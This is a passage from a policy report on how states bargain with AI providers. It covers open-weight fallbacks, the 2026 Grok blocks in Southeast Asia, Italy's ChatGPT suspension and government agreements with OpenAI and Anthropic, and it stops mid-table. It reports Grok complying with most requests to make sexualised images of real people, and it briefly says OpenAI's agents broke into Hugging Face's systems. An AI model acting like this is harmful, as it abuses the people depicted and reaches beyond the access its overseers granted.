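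Data gives most states less leverage than its value to the industry might suggest. User data can help providers improve their models and attract more users. But according to the World Bank, one person's data mostly reveals what similar people's data would also reveal. Even if many users withheld theirs, the companies with the largest collections would keep their advantage. A small language community's data is harder to replace, but its market may be too small for a company to build a specialised model.

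Reputation could matter more. Suppose the ministry depends completely on the service, so its fallback is 0, but leaving would reduce the provider's fallback from 20 to −20 because customers in other countries would hear about the dispute. The state would then get half of 120, or 60, as much as it had before adoption. A provider's reputation in other countries can thus give the state leverage, as a railway that a mining company cannot move does, but only if those customers pay attention and believe the ministry's account.

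A government can also bargain again whenever the contract expires or the provider wants it to adopt a new model, which is a reasonable objection to the idea that its power declines steadily after entry. For instance, the ministry might refuse to move to a new version until it has seen test results in the national language. But the provider can withdraw the old version, and a renewal helps little if no other company can take over the service. In the example, the state stays at 40 with a deadline alone and gets 55 if a rival can also make a serious bid.

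### Rival suppliers and open-weight models

A state has several capable suppliers to choose from. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on an index of general ability by the research group Epoch AI, with Google's newest model close behind. A ministry unhappy with one supplier could probably get similar performance from another.

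All three companies are American, though, and the US government could restrict them all. A second American supplier protects a ministry against a price increase or a dispute with the first, but offers much less protection against US restrictions. A state needs a non-American supplier or a copy of a model that it can run itself to guard against those.

Open-weight models offer both. Raschka measured how far each one trails closed models by finding the first day a public closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between open releases, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier.

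The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which relied on data from 2025, had put the gap at about a year. The two estimates use different indices, so they do not show exactly how fast it has narrowed. AISI, the British government's testing body, provides a more consistent comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On its hacking tests, the gap fell from 6–10 months for open models released during most of 2025 to 4–7 months for two released in 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability.

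A delay of a few months hardly matters to a benefits office. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent Chinese open models can do many of the coding and other tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. These models can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek was less capable on that test. These figures use the companies' advertised prices, and Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its output prices two- to fivefold in August 2026. Other companies can host the same downloaded model, which limits how far any one company can raise its price.

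Running an open model is harder than downloading it. Mozilla found that developers' projects reached production 12 percentage points less often with open models than with closed ones. The most common complaint, from 27 percent of respondents, was the cost of computing and infrastructure, followed closely by security and legal compliance. Mozilla promotes open technology, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems. The World Bank points out that most states would also need foreign chips or a foreign cloud company to run a large model.

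Politics can weaken this fallback too. Eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A country that sells most of its exports to the United States, or relies on it for defence, may hesitate to put a Chinese model in its benefits system. The World Bank argues that such dependence can influence a government's choice even without a threat. It also reports that the share of notable new models with open weights has been falling since 2020, so future versions may not be available on the same terms.

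Open weights also involve a safety trade-off. A provider cannot alter or withdraw a model that the ministry has already downloaded, which removes one source of dependence. But AISI explains that users can remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. The ministry would also have no provider to fix a dangerous fault, so it would have to find and correct the problem itself or pay a contractor.

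An open model can still help a state that never adopts it. If the closed model's provider believes the ministry could switch, the ministry can ask for more. The ministry has to show that it could credibly switch, for example by running some routine claims through the open model each month.

### Why a small state's threat to leave may be weak

Suppose a ministry finds that a model gives nurses dangerous advice in Hausa and asks the provider to fix it. The fix would save lives, but the ministry's bargaining power depends on what would happen if the provider refused. If the clinics have no other tool, cancelling the service could harm patients sooner than it harms the company.

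The difference in size makes this worse. A contract worth $20 million a year would be a serious expense for a small health ministry, but only about 0.03 percent of revenue, or less than three hours of sales, for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. It could go without one ministry's payments during months of negotiations with little effect on its finances.

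The formula's equal split does not account for which side is in more of a hurry. If the ministry cannot go a month without the service, it may accept less than the 40 points in the example.

A provider may also refuse a cheap request because other governments would make it too. Testing a model in one more language might cost $500,000, a small part of a $20 million contract. If sixty governments made the same request, the total would be $30 million, more than the provider would lose by giving up the first contract. The other governments' contracts might well justify the expense, but a provider that expects those governments to accept less testing has a reason to refuse the first request.

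A government can also threaten to block a consumer app, which would not deprive its own agencies of a service they use. But the provider can expect the government to lift the block once enough students and businesses complain. A small state's best chance may be to publish evidence that worries the provider's larger customers, because hospitals that learn of a fault in a nurses' tool in another country will wonder whether their own tools have it.

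### What to agree before adoption

In the example, the state has the most leverage before its agencies depend on the service. It should therefore settle any commitment it considers essential before then, including who will test the model in local languages and what happens if it fails. A promise to discuss safety after the launch postpones that discussion until the state's share has fallen from 60 to 40.

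The World Bank's advice on contracts is mostly about making sure the state has good alternatives if it leaves a provider. The government should own the service's records, settings and corrections, and be able to export them in a format that another supplier can use. The contract should avoid exclusivity, require standard connections to other software, limit price increases and allow the government to invite new bids. These terms matter most for services such as identity checks and decisions about benefits, where a failure would do the most harm.

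AI differs from a mine in ways that call for a few additions. The provider should give notice before it withdraws or replaces a model, early enough for the ministry to test the new one or switch providers. If a telecoms firm or cloud company stands between them, its contract with the provider needs the same terms, because otherwise it cannot keep its promises to the ministry. The ministry should also keep some staff who can process urgent claims by hand.

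The provider could pay a deposit that the state keeps if the provider withdraws early. In the example, a deposit of 10 would reduce the provider's fallback from 20 to 10 and raise the state's from 30 to 40, so the state's share would rise from 55 to 65. The deposit would give a company without local assets something to lose by leaving, much like the mining company's railway. The provider might ask for a higher price in return, and a small state may not be able to get such a term.

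A ministry can test whether it could switch suppliers before it needs to. It could export a month of records, give them to a second supplier and have experienced clerks compare how both systems handle the same hundred claims. The test requires no knowledge of how to train a model, and it may reveal a missing file or an unreadable format while the first supplier still wants the contract.

A government has fewer opportunities to set conditions on consumer apps, because people can adopt them without its approval. But when a telecoms company plans to include a chatbot in its phone packages, its regulator may be able to set conditions before the offer goes on sale. For public services, the most important agreement may be the one for the free pilot, which officials often sign without a lawyer present.

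## What happened when governments restricted AI services already in use?

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Each obtained promises of new safeguards within about three weeks, but it is much less clear whether anyone found out if the company kept them.

xAI had built Grok into X, Musk's social network. Users found that they could reply to a photo of a real person, ask Grok to undress them, and have it post the result in public. At the peak in early January this happened thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). An official needed only an X account to see the harm.

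### How three countries blocked Grok

Indonesia was the first to act. RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, suspended access to Grok on 10 January. Her ministry had made only an initial check, which found that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against pornographic images based on real photos, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. A document from the library of Indonesia's parliament, the DPR, attributes the minister's power to a 2020 regulation on private online services. Article 9 makes each service responsible for keeping prohibited content off its system.

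The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards and citing Section 233 of the country's communications law, which covers obscene content. X's replies mostly described how users could report bad images. The commission decided that this did not address risks in Grok's design, and on 11 January it blocked the tool until "effective safeguards" were in place, as Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports.

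The Philippines followed on 16 January. Its telecoms regulator cut off access to Grok within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). The block lasted five days. xAI promised to disable the features that could create deepfakes and to remove all pornography from the platform.

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives. X had confirmed that the required measures were in place, and Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) mentions no other evidence.

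Indonesia kept its block on Grok the longest. *Indonesia takes hard line against Elon Musk over deepfakes* (Tanamal, 2026) reported that by 14 January X had assured the ministry that Grok would not be used for pornography. The ministry kept the block until X sent a letter describing technical safeguards, limits on certain features, stricter internal rules and a procedure for incidents. On 1 February the ministry announced that it was restoring access on conditions and threatened to block Grok again if X broke its commitments, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

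### Did anyone check the safeguards?

The Philippine government came closest to claiming it had tested Grok. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) describes a technical assessment by several agencies and quotes an official who said they had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied. But the ministry also said it had relied on information from xAI. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that Indonesia promised to verify and continuously test the measures, though only after it had begun restoring access. None of the three announcements included a test result, such as how many harmful requests Grok had refused.

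Reuters showed that such a test could take few resources. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked Grok to make them sexual or humiliating. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) between 14 and 16 January. On 27 and 28 January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access, it complied with 29 of 43 (67 percent). If Grok had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

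These results do not prove that X misled the Asian governments. X had announced stricter limits in unnamed places where such images are illegal, so Grok may have refused the same requests in Jakarta. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which may have concerned the governments most. But a few civil servants in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur could have repeated the test in an afternoon, using photos of themselves.

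The wording of a promise also affects how easily officials can check it. xAI told the Philippines that its platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to The Star's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Read literally, that promise would be broken by a single edited photo. Malaysia asked for "effective" safeguards, which leaves room to argue about how many failures are too many.

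Problems continued elsewhere. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

The blocks probably changed what xAI did. But meaningful oversight also requires governments to be able to tell whether the company kept its promises, and the public evidence does not show that they could.

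### Why did xAI make concessions?

xAI was under pressure from much larger markets at the same time, which makes it hard to credit the blocks with its changes. On 9 January, the day before Indonesia acted, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, though the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January California announced its own, and X announced broader limits on editing images of real people later that day, as PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports.

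The order of events in Malaysia is some evidence that its block mattered. Two formal notices had produced only a description of the reporting button, but X's representatives met officials within ten days of the block. However, X had announced its worldwide changes between the block and the meeting, and may simply have described them to officials. The Philippine case is slightly stronger evidence, because the government blocked Grok after those changes and still received a promise to remove the editing tools.

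The small states could also restrict Grok without losing much. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests from the Reuters reporters, so people who lost access to Grok could switch to a rival that did not create the problem. The rivals' refusals also showed that the safeguards were feasible. In the bargaining formula, the three governments had a good fallback, which they would have lacked if their agencies had depended on Grok.

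Richer states moved more slowly. On 26 January, the European Union opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Canada's privacy watchdog found in June that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law (The Star, *Grok's AI image generation tool violated Canadian privacy law, watchdog says*, 2026). Two American states sued Musk's companies only in November (The Star, *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia could act in days because their laws let officials cut off a service before proving in detail what was wrong with it.

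### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to restrict a major chatbot. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. A fault had recently exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

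OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users itself, so the Garante did not need internet operators to enforce the order. In April the Garante published a list of conditions with deadlines. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April after adding a clearer privacy notice, a form for refusing the use of personal data in training, and a page where users confirmed their age.

Anyone could see these changes, although a child could get past the age check by lying. The less visible problems were harder to settle. OpenAI told the Garante that it was not yet technically possible to correct false statements about people, and offered to delete the information instead. The dispute over training data continued long after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company contested the fine.

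Italy had specialist privacy lawyers and a European law that allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Other European authorities were also asking questions, so OpenAI risked far more than the Italian market. A state without such neighbours could copy the Italian regulator's conditions, but it could not threaten a company with losses on that scale.

### Twitter in Nigeria and Worldcoin in Kenya

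Nigeria blocked Twitter, now X, for 222 days, from 5 June 2021 to 13 January 2022. Twitter had deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari that many readers took as a threat against separatists. The government said people were using the platform to undermine the country's existence. When it lifted the block, it said Twitter had agreed to register a Nigerian company, appoint a representative and pay local taxes.

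Officials could check the first of these promises in the company register without understanding how Twitter's software worked, but the promises did little to protect the platform's users. In July 2022 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that the suspension had violated freedom of expression. A block can therefore get a company to negotiate even when the government had no right to impose it.

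Kenya's dispute was with Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It scanned people's irises to prove that they were human and gave them cryptocurrency in return. In May 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner told the company behind it to stop collecting this data, but the scanning continued. After long queues formed in Nairobi, the interior ministry suspended the project on 2 August, and police seized equipment.

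The commissioner had the expertise, but the police were under the ministry's control. Worldcoin also needed devices and staff in Kenya, so the state had equipment it could seize, which it would not have with a chatbot run from abroad. In May 2025 the High Court found that the company had broken the data protection law and ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision. An inspector can watch someone delete a file but will find it much harder to confirm that no copy remains abroad.

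### What the cases have in common

| Case | Trigger | Expertise needed to act | Duration | Main concession | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Indonesia (2026) | Sexualised images | Very little | 22 days | Written plan of safeguards | Testing promised after restoration |
| Grok, Malaysia (2026) | Sexualised images | Very little | 12 days | Confirmation of new safeguards | Company's word, then monitoring |
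| Grok, Philippines (2026) | Sexualised images | Very little | 5 days | Promise to remove image manipulation | Official check, no published results |
| ChatGPT, Italy (2023) | Data exposure and privacy | Privacy lawyers | About 4 weeks | Privacy notice, opt-out form, age check | Visible changes, then a long investigation |
| Twitter, Nigeria (2021–22) | Deleted presidential post | None | 222 days | Local registration and taxes, according to the government | Public records |
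| Worldcoin, Kenya (from 2023) | Iris scanning | Privacy lawyers | Open-ended | None at first; court-ordered deletion later | Supervision by the data commissioner |

In all of these cases, officials could act without measuring a model's abilities. They learned of the problem from posts, queues or an incident that the company had disclosed. Most of the concessions that companies made quickly, such as a filter, a form or a local office, did not require changing the underlying model.

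The sample favours successful cases because journalists write about governments that block a famous product and get a response, but rarely about letters that companies ignore. Kenya's first instruction to Worldcoin and Malaysia's first notice about Grok would have attracted little attention if nothing had followed. Six blocks cannot show how often such threats work, particularly since three concerned the same product in the same month.

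### When the harm is hidden

Later in 2026, Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, faced a misuse of AI that it could not detect itself. In September, Anthropic disclosed that someone had used its model Claude to build a system for targeting voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) adds that the operators had tried and failed to win a contract from the MCMC. According to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026), the operation used about 1,000 fake accounts on X and an invented news outlet, and Anthropic linked it to a technology company in Istanbul that sold such services.

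*Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the MCMC asked Anthropic for details, which it planned to study before deciding on legal action. On 23 November, more than ten weeks after the disclosure, it was still waiting for them. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reports that a member of parliament complained that the deputy minister had given the same answer on 11 November. The same regulator had blocked Grok eight days after issuing its first notice.

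Blocking Claude in Malaysia would have achieved little, because Anthropic had already disrupted the operation and the suspected operators were in Turkey. The government wanted information, which a company can withhold whether or not it has users in the country. Punishing the provider that had reported the misuse could also discourage other providers from reporting misuse.

Public complaints work much better when victims can see what has happened than when a model becomes better at planning a cyberattack, which nobody complains about. Online services removed 13,883 manipulated images and similar items, about 400 a month, at the MCMC's request between January 2024 and October 2026 after people complained about them, according to The Star's *13,883 deepfake content items removed, 61 cases of AI misuse being probed* (2026). If Grok's safeguards fail again, the same people will probably tell the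 regulator.

Even the United States needed help to discover the flaw behind its June order against two Anthropic models. Masnick (2026) writes that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, tipped off the government. Officials could then act immediately because Anthropic was under their jurisdiction. A host state with no such informant would not have known it had a reason to restrict the models.

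These few cases therefore suggest that blocks work better against visible harms. Visibility helps a government decide whether to act, judge the company's response, and notice if the problem returns. For a hidden capability, it would need an evaluator or a well-informed third party at each of these steps.

### Users who get round a block

Italians soon found ways to keep using ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Over the same period, searches and network data showed more use of tools for avoiding censorship.

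A block can put pressure on a company even if some users evade it. Many casual users will not install a virtual private network to reach one chatbot when they can easily use a rival, and a provider that wants to grow needs those users. Even without evasion, the block on Grok did not stop people abroad from making fake images of Indonesian women.

Evasion of a block matters more when the danger comes from a few determined people. A block on an image tool that 95 percent of users obey should sharply reduce the number of abusive images. But if the government fears that a model can help someone break into a hospital's network, the 5 percent who evade the block probably include the people it is worried about.

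Some restrictions are narrower and easier to enforce. In October 2026 Sweden's government offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude on staff computers (Euronews, *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why*, 2026). An employer controls its own machines, and such a rule leaves the service available to the public. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) notes that American states can already restrict who uses AI, what it may do and where people may use it. A ministry worried about patient records could likewise keep a chatbot out of its hospitals while it negotiates, without provoking objections from students who use it elsewhere.

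### The danger of censorship

Indonesia had earlier used the regulation behind the Grok block for a different purpose, to make online services register with the government. On 30 July 2022 its communications ministry blocked eight websites that had not registered, including PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam. The ministry soon reopened PayPal temporarily so that people could move their money. Individuals and civil-society groups sued the minister over the blocks, and the International Commission of Jurists (2023) intervened in the case.

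The same regulation contains the technical procedure for restoring access, according to a summary from the Constitutional Court of Indonesia. The ministry can therefore decide that a service has broken the rules, block it, and judge when it has done enough to return. These powers allowed the ministry to act against Grok within days. They would also make it easy to block a chatbot for accurately describing a corruption scandal, and a provider might agree to censor those answers as readily as it agreed to filter pornography.

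Technical capacity would not remove this danger, since a government with excellent evaluators can censor too. A requirement to publish evidence would make abuse harder, because a court or a journalist could check the regulator's reasons. The regulator would have to show which requests produced illegal images, set a pass mark for restoring access, and release the results of the repeat test. In the Grok case, that would have meant publishing a few dozen requests and the number that Grok refused. Nigeria could not have published comparable evidence about Twitter.

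## What do AI companies' agreements with governments contain, and what do home governments add?

Most dealings between governments and AI companies are friendlier than blocking a company's products. The company usually offers training, free or cheap access to its products, and help for local businesses. Few of the agreements signed in 2025 and 2026 include a public promise about the model itself. The company's home government may also help it win the deal or oppose rules that the host state wants to impose.

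### OpenAI's agreement with Chile

In November 2026 Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that usually has no legal force. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes the deal as non-binding. The memorandum involves no investment or purchase, and the two sides will settle the details later, including what each provides.

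The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page agreement between OpenAI and Chile's science ministry, and Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026) reprints the newspaper's account. OpenAI and the ministry will explore using ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, and products for education, health and cybersecurity. OpenAI representatives will join monthly working meetings with the ministry. The agreement does not require OpenAI to build anything in Chile or Chile to buy anything. Future contracts will set the rules for data handling and security.

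Much of the criticism in Chile concerns data. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reports that the memorandum does not authorise OpenAI to use state databases. It also reports that the researcher Claudia López has warned that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information in one company. According to El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026), the agreement includes confidentiality terms, and opposition politicians have taken the matter to the comptroller, who reviews the legality of government decisions.

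Confidentiality can help a state get information from a company. Firestone shared its own figures with Liberia only after the government promised to keep them secret. But in Chile, confidentiality could also prevent legislators from learning what OpenAI tells the ministry about faults in its models.

Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a Chilean computer scientist, asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company with so few ethics. The day before OpenAI announced the deal, California had sued the company over alleged safety failures. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither OpenAI nor the ministry has published anything that gives Chile the right to be told about such an incident.

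Chile has conceded little to OpenAI so far, so it can still ask for more. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first stage of the agreement is free and that public bodies will pay for any specific projects they want. Since a free pilot can make a ministry dependent on its supplier, Chile would do best to demand safety terms early in the free stage.

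### Agreements in other countries

OpenAI's agreements with governments vary a lot. Constantin reports that Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot. Abu Dhabi signed four deals with OpenAI in November, covering permits and investments. OpenAI's agreement with Singapore commits more than S$300 million (about US$234 million) to the local AI industry, according to the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Chile has about three times as many people as Singapore but got no such commitment, so population alone does not explain what OpenAI offers.

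Anthropic has agreements with Rwanda and Kenya, both lower-income states. Its three-year memorandum with Rwanda, signed in February 2026, covers health, education and government software. It followed a project with the training company ALX to bring AI into teaching. The partners reported that project's first-year results in November (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). Anthropic's joint declaration with Kenya covers safety as well as skills, research and uses in government, according to Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*.

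In December 2025, xAI and El Salvador announced that Grok would tutor more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. They also said they would develop guidance on responsible use in classrooms. Weeks later, users were asking Grok to undress people in photos. A good contract would have let the education ministry demand an explanation and suspend the project, but xAI and the government did not release a contract with the announcement.

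For most of these agreements, the safety terms are unknown because the full text is not public.

| Agreement | Company offers | State offers | Safety terms | Binding force | Publication | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Chile | Training, advice, help for startups | Regular contact with public bodies | Training in safe use; data security left to later contracts | Non-binding | Company summary; press obtained the text | No commitment to continue |
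| OpenAI–Malta | ChatGPT Plus, free to citizens | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Announcement | Unknown |
| OpenAI–Abu Dhabi | Work on permits and investments | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Announcement | Unknown |
| OpenAI–Poland (NASK) | Joint safety research | Safety researchers and a cyber response team | Plans to test models and improve safeguards | Agreement to explore collaboration | Company summary | Unknown |
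| Anthropic–Singapore | Technical exchanges, help with adoption | Experience in testing models | Exchanges to evaluate models; no priority access before release | Memorandum; force unknown | Announcement | Unknown |
| Anthropic–Rwanda | Access to Claude, training | Use in schools, clinics and ministries | Unknown | Memorandum; force unknown | Announcement | Three-year term; other terms unknown |
| Anthropic–Kenya | Cooperation on skills and research | Unknown | Safety is a topic; terms unknown | Joint declaration; force unknown | Announcement | Unknown |
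| xAI–El Salvador | Grok as a school tutor | Access to over a million pupils | Unknown | Unknown | Announcement | Unknown |

Even if a secret agreement contains strong safety terms, teachers in El Salvador cannot report breaches of terms they have never seen, and other governments cannot ask for the same terms.

### Training in safe use

Training for civil servants and a company's commitments about its model protect people in different ways. *OpenAI for Chile* (Schock, 2026) lists the training topics planned for Chilean officials, including checking the AI's answers, protecting sensitive data and keeping humans in control. A clerk who has taken the course might notice that a chatbot has invented a deadline in a letter about benefits. She can correct that letter, but the chatbot may make the same mistake in the next one, and the memorandum does not oblige OpenAI to fix the problem.

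A commitment about the model would require OpenAI, for example, to test the model on Chilean benefits law before an update or to tell the ministry about serious faults. Staff training changes what the state's own employees do, so it is not meaningful oversight of the provider.

The training could still give Chile something to bargain with. OpenAI and the ministry may run workshops for people who then teach their colleagues. If fifty of those people kept a shared record of the errors they found, the ministry could bring it to the monthly meetings and later check whether those errors had stopped.

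### Which states get to test models

The agreements that deal most directly with testing are with countries that already have testers. *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland's NASK institute* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan to evaluate advanced models, look for weaknesses and improve safeguards. NASK is a state-owned research institute that houses Poland's AI safety institute and CERT Polska, the team that responds to cyberattacks on Polish networks.

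CERT Polska had already used OpenAI's cybersecurity models, which it gained access to in July 2026, to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, all since fixed. OpenAI therefore got a capable partner and good publicity.

Even this agreement's public terms commit OpenAI to little. OpenAI describes it as an agreement "to explore collaboration", and EconoTimes' *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the company gave no budget, timetable, first projects or testing methods. The public terms would not require OpenAI to delay a release if NASK found a dangerous fault.

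Singapore's agreement with Anthropic has similar limits. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models. Anthropic's representatives praised Singapore's long record of testing, but the company's head of policy for the region said the country would not get priority access to unreleased models. He also said Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which lets the company decide the timing.

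Singapore also offers Anthropic money and skilled customers. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026, and more than 1,500 officers of its government technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool. A poor state can rarely offer money or skilled customers on that scale.

Access to the most powerful security tools follows a similar pattern. In a statement on its national security partnerships, OpenAI lists eight countries, all rich, as partners with trusted access to its cyber models: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands. It also lists EU institutions. OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, because a model that finds flaws in routers can also help someone attack them. But a country without access cannot build the record of useful work that helped make Poland an attractive partner.

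### The American export programme

OpenAI says that the US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program supports its partnership with Chile and that the company is an "anchor partner" of the programme. President Donald Trump created the programme by executive order in July 2025 as the American AI Exports Program. The order invited companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, cybersecurity and applications. US agencies can support these packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's rivals.

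OpenAI has similar goals. In a 2025 document on its programme for foreign governments, it promised to build an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A host state that wants OpenAI to move important computing power abroad is therefore asking the company to depart from its stated plan.

The programme could benefit Chile if it brings cheaper services or pays for training. It could also make disputes harder for Chile, because if its ministry suspended an OpenAI service, the company could complain to a US department that had helped arrange the partnership. Kennecott gained similar protection in Chile when the US government insured its loan to the state.

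The Commerce Department has several roles in AI that can conflict. It promotes American models abroad, houses the government's testing body (now called CAISSI), and in June 2026 imposed the licence rule that led Anthropic to switch off two models. A government negotiating under the export programme could ask the department to provide CAISSI's test results with the product and to give notice before it restricts access. The department might refuse to share results that would help attackers, but it could still confirm which version its staff had tested and whether the provider had fixed any problems they found.

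### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

The declaration is a political statement and does not give its members a right to test one another's models. It mainly addresses the risk that a hostile country could cut off supplies or gain control of sensitive technology. A member might get better access to chips and investment, which would help it run its own evaluations. But the signatories also promise to protect technology from "countries of concern", which in practice mainly means China. A government that had planned to use a Chinese model as its fallback might find that choice harder to justify after joining.

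India has a large enough market to join and still bargain with American providers. A small mineral exporter would have less room to bargain. It might get a buyer for its lithium while its health ministry got no new information about the chatbot in its clinics, so it would need to ask for the lithium deal and the information together.

### Do trade agreements prevent testing?

Some trade agreements stop governments from forcing companies to disclose software code. A typical clause is Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020. Under it, a member may not demand "transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" from another member's company as a condition for importing, selling or using the company's product. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code.

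The clause still lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. The digital trade chapter also exempts government procurement, so a ministry can negotiate for deeper access when it buys a service.

Suppose Mexico required every chatbot sold to schools to pass a test of 1,000 harmful requests in Nahuatl, an indigenous language. The clause should not prevent this test, because the testers would send the requests through the ordinary interface and never see any code. Mexico would still have to treat American and Mexican companies alike.

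The law is less clear on whether a regulator may examine a model's internals. The code that trains a model is plainly source code, but the model's parameters are billions of numbers produced by training, and they do not fit easily into the agreement's definition of an algorithm as a sequence of steps. No trade panel has decided whether that definition covers them. A regulator investigating a particular incident would have a stronger legal case than one that demanded every provider's parameters before sale.

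Critics, including the legal scholar Kristina Irion, have argued that these clauses could obstruct scrutiny of AI. The exception covers regulators and courts, for example, but does not mention independent researchers. In October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for such a rule in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave room for new laws on technology companies.

Whether such a clause applies also depends on where the software's owner is from. Chile belongs to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement with a similar clause, but that clause protects only software owned by people and companies from other member countries. The United States is not a member, so OpenAI could not normally use the clause against Chile.

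In its October 2025 trade deal with the United States, Malaysia made a wider promise not to require American companies to hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. A provider could argue that unpublished safety tests are proprietary knowledge. A test that Malaysian officials ran themselves on a public chatbot would be much harder to challenge.

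### Trade pressure over digital rules

A government with the legal right to regulate an AI company may still fear retaliation from the company's home state. In 2025 and 2026, the United States made trade threats against several countries over their digital rules.

| Target | American objection | American action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, June 2025 | Tax on large digital companies | Ended trade talks | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
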